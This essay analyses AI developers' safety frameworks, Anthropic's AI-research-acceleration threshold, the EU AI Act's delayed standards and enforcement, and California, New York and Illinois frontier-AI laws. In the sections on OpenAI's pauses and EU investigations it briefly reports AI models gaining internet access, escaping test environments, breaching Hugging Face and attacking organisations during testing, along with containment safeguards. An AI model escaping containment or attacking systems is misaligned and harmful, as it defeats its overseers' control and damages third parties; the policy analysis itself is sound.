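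The promise to match careful competitors follows the logic of the assurance game, but Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of those competitors. Suppose there are four relevant rivals, each with an independent 95% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four have them is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The developer in the earlier example needed to be 83% confident before adopting, so it would not adopt here. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies.

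If every developer adopted this promise, they could all wait for each other indefinitely. Only the promise about being ahead would make someone act first, and it lapses once Anthropic decides it has lost its lead.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had competitor clauses as well. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer built or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, so the minimum level of protection would depend on the least careful developer.

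Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was closer to Anthropic's present approach. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the field and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did too. The framework didn't include OpenAI's list of conditions.

Amazon's framework from the same month had no such clause. Amazon committed not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. But its weapons threshold measures how much a model helps beyond existing tools, and those tools can include rivals' models. The "uniquely enable" test quoted earlier from another company's policy works similarly, since a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a competitor's model would enable it equally well. A company can therefore relax its standards when rivals do, even if its framework has no competitor clause.

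### The research-acceleration threshold

Anthropic has one numerical threshold that comes close to a full safety metric. It addresses the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Version 3.0 of its safety framework set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

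Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The normal rate is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

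In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. A laboratory could double its researchers' output and still fall well short of that.

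On November 5, 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after eleven weeks at the company. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

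The figure depends heavily on choices that Anthropic's policy leaves open. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

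The table translates these rates into Anthropic's example to show how far apart they are. It assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective scale, so progress at *k* times the normal rate means 9^*k*-fold growth. The 9 is only illustrative.

| Rate of progress | Multiple of normal (*k*) | Growth in effective scale per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 9-fold |
| Estimate including other companies' models | 1.4 | 22-fold |
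| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |

Anthropic had already come very close to its threshold in the August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just under 2; Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the threshold.

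Even well-informed people read the evidence differently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought in November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

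On November 10, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. A week earlier, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Using forecasts makes sense for an early warning, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but it also makes the decision hard to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

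The determination had little visible effect. The policy ties several plans to the threshold: the security research, comprehensive logging of AI development with AI searching the logs for trouble, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better attempts to defeat Anthropic's own filters. Some of this work was under way or complete. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 it met a goal for testing its filters, almost three months early. The threshold also makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. But Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, so even that requirement may not apply yet. The policy does not require a pause. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's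 news or policy pages.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously defined its highest research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Under the old policy, meeting that threshold would have had much greater consequences, because Anthropic would have had to secure its models against state-backed thieves, pause, or invoke its competitor clause. It removed this requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold, although it had revised the definition in the meantime.

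This sequence looks bad for Anthropic, but it also supports one of the company's arguments for the change. When crossing a threshold means a long pause, the people who judge whether the company has crossed it have a strong reason to say it hasn't. Anthropic could admit to crossing this one partly because the admission had few consequences. The prospectus may also have helped, because companies selling shares can be liable for leaving out important risks. A regulator designing a metric faces the same trade-off if it lets developers judge themselves, because a stronger consequence makes the threshold matter more but makes an honest answer less likely.

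### The argument over acting alone

Karnofsky also defends the rewrite because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. He rejects the label "prisoner's dilemma", but in the terms used earlier, such a company is the holdout that gets 3 while its rival adopts. He also expects that a pause in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told *Time* in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

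Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, accept that the collective-action problem is real. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work would send a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that people would react the same way if it only admitted to high risk in a Risk Report. Karnofsky replies that a company in the lead is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out of the race. That may be true, but the argument works only if the leader eventually proposes a truce and others accept it.

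Some of Williams and Freund's other criticisms are harder to answer. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have put it far behind a careless rival, so the collective-action problem doesn't explain why they are missing. Karnofsky worries that rigid promises can force a company into wasteful work, which is a fair objection to a detailed security standard but a weak one to a board vote. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames the collective-action problem should push harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed legislation covering all frontier developers.

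Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Anthropic therefore tells investors that it needs the capability that triggers an early warning in its safety policy. This gives it a commercial reason to find the collective-action argument convincing, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

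A harsher public statement of November 18, 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic over the same race. The statement's organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Anthropic drew part of the criticism by moving first, since nobody can accuse a developer of abandoning a pause it never promised, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to promise less.

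### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without making either pause conditional on other companies, so the claim that no frontier developer will stop unless its rivals do is false as a general rule. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

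But these pauses set OpenAI back far less than the pause Anthropic had promised would have set Anthropic back. Eleven days is a small loss compared with the delay of years that Karnofsky feared. OpenAI also had its own reasons to regain control of a model that could reach the internet, since it would bear much of the blame for any damage. In the game described earlier, that reduces the loss from adopting alone, perhaps enough to make adoption the best choice whatever rivals do. Protection against state-backed thieves is a much harder case because much of the benefit depends on what other companies do.

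OpenAI stopped in September because of an incident. It had published no threshold for stopping or resuming, so its rivals had no metric to copy. The safeguards it introduced afterwards are easier to imitate. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to test their containment continually, and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A rival could adopt the 35-second limit, or a regulator could require it, and either could check it by timing a halt.

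## The EU AI Act and the standards that came late

A government could turn a company's number, such as OpenAI's 35-second limit, into law. The EU's AI Act is one of the broadest AI laws in the world, but it contains few such numbers. The best known is a threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to need extra safeguards. This threshold doesn't measure whether a model is safe. The rest of the Act mostly states general requirements and relies on others to supply the tests.

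### How a requirement becomes a test

Many of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in, for example, hiring, education, public benefits or policing. Others are safety components of products that European law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the company that builds the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it and must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act gives no figure.

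CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, have the job of filling in the detail. The European Commission sends them a request, their joint AI committee (JTC 21) drafts a standard, and national members comment and vote. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited this way gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

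Providers can use their own methods instead, but must show that those methods are good enough. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, some manufacturers can avoid an outside inspection only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, to every high-risk requirement. They don't have that option until those standards exist.

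This arrangement spares legislators from choosing pass marks. But standards build on consensus, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre notes, so companies that would have to pass the tests have a say in them.

### How the deadline moved

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the committee began writing standards for a law that was still changing. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives the original deadline as April 2025, while Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives it as August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met it, providers would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

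In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, still opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. To catch up, CEN and CENELEC put off new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request and, as the trade-union confederation ETUC (2025) reported, asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish key drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if national members had approved it at the earlier enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. A member that finds a flawed test in an otherwise acceptable draft must therefore vote against the whole draft or accept the flaw for now.

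The Commission proposed a delay after all in November 2025. Under its plan, the high-risk duties would have started some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. The latest possible start was December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made those two deadlines the fixed start dates. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes it as a way to ensure that the necessary standards were in place before the duties began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

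The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for safety components. The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities. Late standards were therefore a major cause, but the duties might have been delayed even if the standards had been finished on time.

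A fixed date gives companies less reason to delay the standards. If a law takes effect only once the standards are ready, a company on the standards committee can postpone the law by prolonging the debate. With a fixed date, it would have to comply without the presumption of conformity that the standards provide. But the original date was fixed too, and legislators moved it within a week of the deadline. Companies may reasonably expect them to do so again.

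The Act also has a grace period under which a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that expects a demanding standard therefore has a reason to launch its current design before that date.

CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on October 19. The standard covers quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as part of a suite of standards still in development. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for its management system, but not for the accuracy of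 its AI. It can document every test it performs without having an external threshold for passing.

### What a provider must decide about accuracy

Just Security gives the example of a company that sells a public agency a system to screen benefit claims for fraud. No standard sets an acceptable rate of false alarms or defines adequate human review or sufficient accuracy across demographic groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The provider is left to decide how readily the system flags claims.

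| Setting | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 99.0% |
| Flags cautiously | 600 | 495 | 55% | 99.1% |
| Flags readily | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 95.0% |

A system that flags nothing is 99% accurate because almost every claim is honest, but it catches no fraud. The third setting catches 90% of the fraud, and a provider could truthfully advertise that figure even though 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used, but lets them choose the metrics. An agency under pressure to save money may prefer the third setting, while claimants would probably choose the second.

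The provider also has to decide how to test. If the agency investigates only flagged claims, nobody knows how much fraud the system misses, so the figures for the share of fraud caught are guesswork. Averages can also hide differences between groups. The third setting flags 5% of honest claims overall, which could mean 4% for four-fifths of claimants and 9% for everyone else. Someone has to decide which groups to compare and whether a gap like that is acceptable.

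Human oversight raises the same difficulty. The third setting produces 5,850 flags. Reviewing them would take 2,925 hours at half an hour each, or about 490 hours at five minutes each, but at the faster pace caseworkers will probably approve most of what the system suggests. The Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no minimum review time and no rate at which reviewers should catch planted errors.

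These requirements can also conflict. Just Security points out that the system with the best accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity may be one that people can't effectively oversee. The Act requires all four and relies on the missing standards to set how much accuracy a provider may give up for better oversight.

### Do providers write the standard by default?

Just Security argues that a provider that has to certify its system against a vague requirement must first write down what it takes the requirement to mean. If the system later harms people, courts and regulators will look for a benchmark, and the provider's own documents may be the only one available. Providers run some risk by going first, since a court could reject their interpretation, but they also get to shape the rule that will apply to them.

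The article's most striking example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, disproportionately targeting parents with immigrant backgrounds. Just Security argues that a published limit on errors could have forced a correction earlier. That seems plausible, although much of the harm came from how severely officials treated people after flagging them. The case is weaker evidence that an organisation's own definition becomes the law, because the Dutch authorities' practices were discredited and the government resigned over them in 2021.

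American hiring law shows what can happen when officials do set the metric. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids unjustified disparities between groups but doesn't define how large a disparity must be. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is generally a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This gave employers a number set by regulators rather than by the companies selling the tests. Nobody has replaced the guidelines, although the agencies wrote them for paper-and-pencil tests and, as Just Security notes, they don't fully fit the AI hiring tools employers use today.

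That history also supports the main reply to Just Security, that an early standard can lock in the wrong test and outlast the technology it was written for. NIST similarly warns about standards that get ahead of the science. European officials have also been cautious about frontier models. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, the EU bases risk thresholds on peer-reviewed science before putting them into policy, whereas the United States relies mainly on internal or industry-driven standards.

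The reply is much stronger for frontier models than for fraud screening. When AISI's newest hacking test was released, it already couldn't distinguish the best models from stronger ones, but a false-alarm rate will mean the same thing in ten years. The committee could require every provider to report that rate for each group now and set the pass mark later. Choosing an acceptable rate is mostly a judgement about fairness and public money, which further research on the algorithms won't settle.

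A finished standard may favour providers as well. Just Security notes that companies in the working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, raised concerns about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). If companies dominate the committee, a published standard could still contain their preferred test, but unlike a provider's private documents, it would apply to all of them equally.

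### The fallback that the Commission has not used

The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and they can also cover general-purpose models. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could therefore move first when regulators and developers are waiting for each other, and it has legal authority that an insurer or a large buyer lacks.

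The text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute sets two main conditions for using this power. The standards bodies must have failed, for example by missing their deadline or delivering work that doesn't meet the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable harmonised standard, with none expected "within a reasonable period". The first condition was easy to meet by 2025. The second is harder, because a committee that always seems a few months from finishing can prevent the power from being used without ever delivering a standard.

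The Commission must also consult the Act's Advisory Forum when drafting a common specification. According to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission appointed the Forum only on June 1, 2026, two months before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on November 16.

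The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk systems. The July amendment lists them, along with standards, as late, and calls for the Commission to have supporting measures ready by the new dates. European lawmakers could have pressed the Commission to write the missing tests, but postponing the duties was easier because it avoided a dispute over any particular number and most of the companies affected welcomed more time. The people who bear the risk of a bad fraud screen or hiring tool got nothing in return for the delay.

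### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers have had duties since August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among these risks.

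These providers have a voluntary Code of Practice in place of harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The Code gives the frontier safety framework a role in European law. A company that signs defines its own measurable tiers for each systemic risk. These are usually levels of capability, and at least one must be a tier that the company's model has not yet reached. The company also sets the criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin and explains its choices. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must act before going ahead.

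This improves on a purely voluntary framework because a company must choose a pass mark and defend it. But two companies can still choose different pass marks for the same danger, as they can under California's law. The Code is also vague about some of the roles involved. Companies are supposed to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how to interpret those four roles, and offered companies a checklist.

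The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under the July amendment, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although a provider can rely on one to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which under the original Act would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. Legislators considered this power unnecessary because codes have so little legal effect, but removing it gave up a possible way to extend the signatories' agreement to all providers.

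The Commission's enforcement powers are much stronger. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can evaluate a model if the information it receives is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk.

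An evaluator working for the Commission could get far better access than METR had when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to demand a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train for them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

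Under the regulation, the Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with the developer in the past 12 months. This protects independence, but it could count against evaluators such as METR, whose experience comes from working inside the companies.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It was also adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies (Fortune, 2026).

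In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

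The Commission may open formal proceedings next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open them as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

It would first have to show that the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's wording partly supports this view, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use.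 No court has yet decided how that duty fits with the exemption.

If the Act does apply, the Commission has no agreed metric for containment. It would have to start from general duties, such as reducing systemic risk and maintaining adequate cybersecurity, then turn to the Code and the promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in their own frameworks. Here too, a precise promise would be easier to fault than a vague one. The Commission can reject a framework as inadequate, but it would then have to explain what an adequate one contains.

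A first case also carries risks for the Commission. The Next Web reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A defeat in court over the research exemption could leave much internal testing outside the Act. The Commission therefore has reason to consider a settlement, and the Act allows it to make a company's commitments binding. For example, OpenAI could offer its 35-second limit for halting a job, and the Commission could make that limit legally binding. It would apply only to OpenAI, unless the Commission obtained the same commitment from its rivals.

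## State laws that let developers choose their own thresholds

Three American states already require large developers to write a frontier safety framework and follow it, without negotiating with each company. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Under all three laws, the developer chooses the capability thresholds and decides what counts as passing.

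### What the laws require

SB 53 imposes most of its duties on "large frontier developers". According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, these are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that meets only the computing test has lighter duties and is exempt from the law's civil penalties.

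The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it sets its thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. But the law doesn't set an acceptable probability for any of these. One developer could accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 while its rival accepted only one in a million, and both could comply.

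Under California's law, information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't claim this exemption on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives similar information. It can still put a test like "uniquely enable" in its own framework, and under that test the rival's chatbot would matter.

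When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a failure to follow the company's own framework.

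New York copied most of this design. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the RAISE Act as harmonising directly with SB 53, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

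Illinois added a yearly audit. Its law, signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether companies have met "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), not whether those standards are strict enough. The framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

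Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers could give up that much of the market, so the states have largely solved the problem of getting every rival to publish a framework, but they haven't required developers to use the same thresholds.

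### What California gave up to go first

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. SB 53 dropped several of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

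Legislators then weakened the new bill further. *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025) lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

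A provision in amendments that the same Assembly committee described earlier in 2025 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and to document what they did about it. That would have brought the law closer to a safety metric, but the provision was dropped. The final law requires a summary of the assessments and their results, which may not show whether a model exceeded a threshold.

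### The argument for starting with disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, mainly argues that a legislature that doesn't know the right threshold can at least find out which ones companies use. It presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, the state checks their claims, and later laws can draw on what the state learns. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

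In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is generally sceptical of regulation, so its support suggests that this design is politically easier than a numerical limit. The design also makes it less risky for the regulator to act instead of waiting, because nobody can blame California for choosing a bad number.

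But the evidence may be hard to compare. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. If one company reports how often its model helps a novice complete a laboratory task and another reports the opinions of a panel of biologists, the state can't tell which model is more dangerous. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

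Much of the evidence will also stay out of public view. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised report on incidents is due by January 1, 2027. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must generally describe and justify the redactions. State officials may learn far more than rival developers or independent researchers, who could use that evidence to propose a common metric if they had it.

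### Why a vague promise is safer

The main objection is that the laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. If OpenAI's framework had contained the 10% limit imagined earlier for AISI's supply-chain test, releasing GPT-6 Astra would have exposed the company to a penalty. If a rival that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" released a model with the same test result, the attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate under a standard the rival wrote itself.

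These laws penalise a developer that publishes no framework, but not one that publishes a vague framework. A developer that commits to a numerical threshold takes on a new risk of being penalised. In the game between developers, a penalty for holding out could make joint adoption stable, but the penalties in these laws add to the disadvantage of being first to set a threshold.

However, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that could face it. Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025), so one maximum penalty would have added a few percent to that cost. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, but a company's lawyers probably worry more about the publicity and about customers or shareholders using a finding against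 it in other lawsuits.

SB 53 also lets a developer avoid breaking a promise by changing its framework, which it can do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes a precise promise less risky for the developer, but it gives rivals less of the confidence they need in an assurance game to match it, because the developer could withdraw the promise and explain why a month later.

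Illinois' audits could make developers either less or more willing to commit to specific numbers. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test the promised number of times, but it is much harder to check whether the company exercised "reasonable judgement", so a cautious company has another reason to avoid numbers. But auditors have to sign their conclusions and may refuse to do so without something measurable to check. Because the developer hires the auditor and can look for a less strict one, the audits seem more likely to discourage numbers unless Illinois sets minimum standards for them.

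Frameworks published since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 partly support the objection. Anthropic loosened its framework the following month, as a company would if it feared being held to its promises. But Anthropic attributed the change to its rivals' behaviour, and it had removed some numbers in 2024, before any of these laws existed. It also made its research-acceleration threshold more precise in April 2026.

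Precise wording doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict either. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the safety report that Anthropic published with that model, supported the decision to release it but described the process behind that decision as "breaking down". The main problem was that the model's capabilities were hard to judge. Legal liability didn't cause that problem, and tighter wording would only partly solve it.

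### Does 10^26 cover today's models?

The laws do set one number for the models themselves, a threshold of 10^26 training operations. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. The threshold was meant to identify the most capable models, and at first it seemed likely to capture more of them each year. In early 2025, Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

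In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Algorithmic progress had contributed more to recent capability gains than additional computing power.

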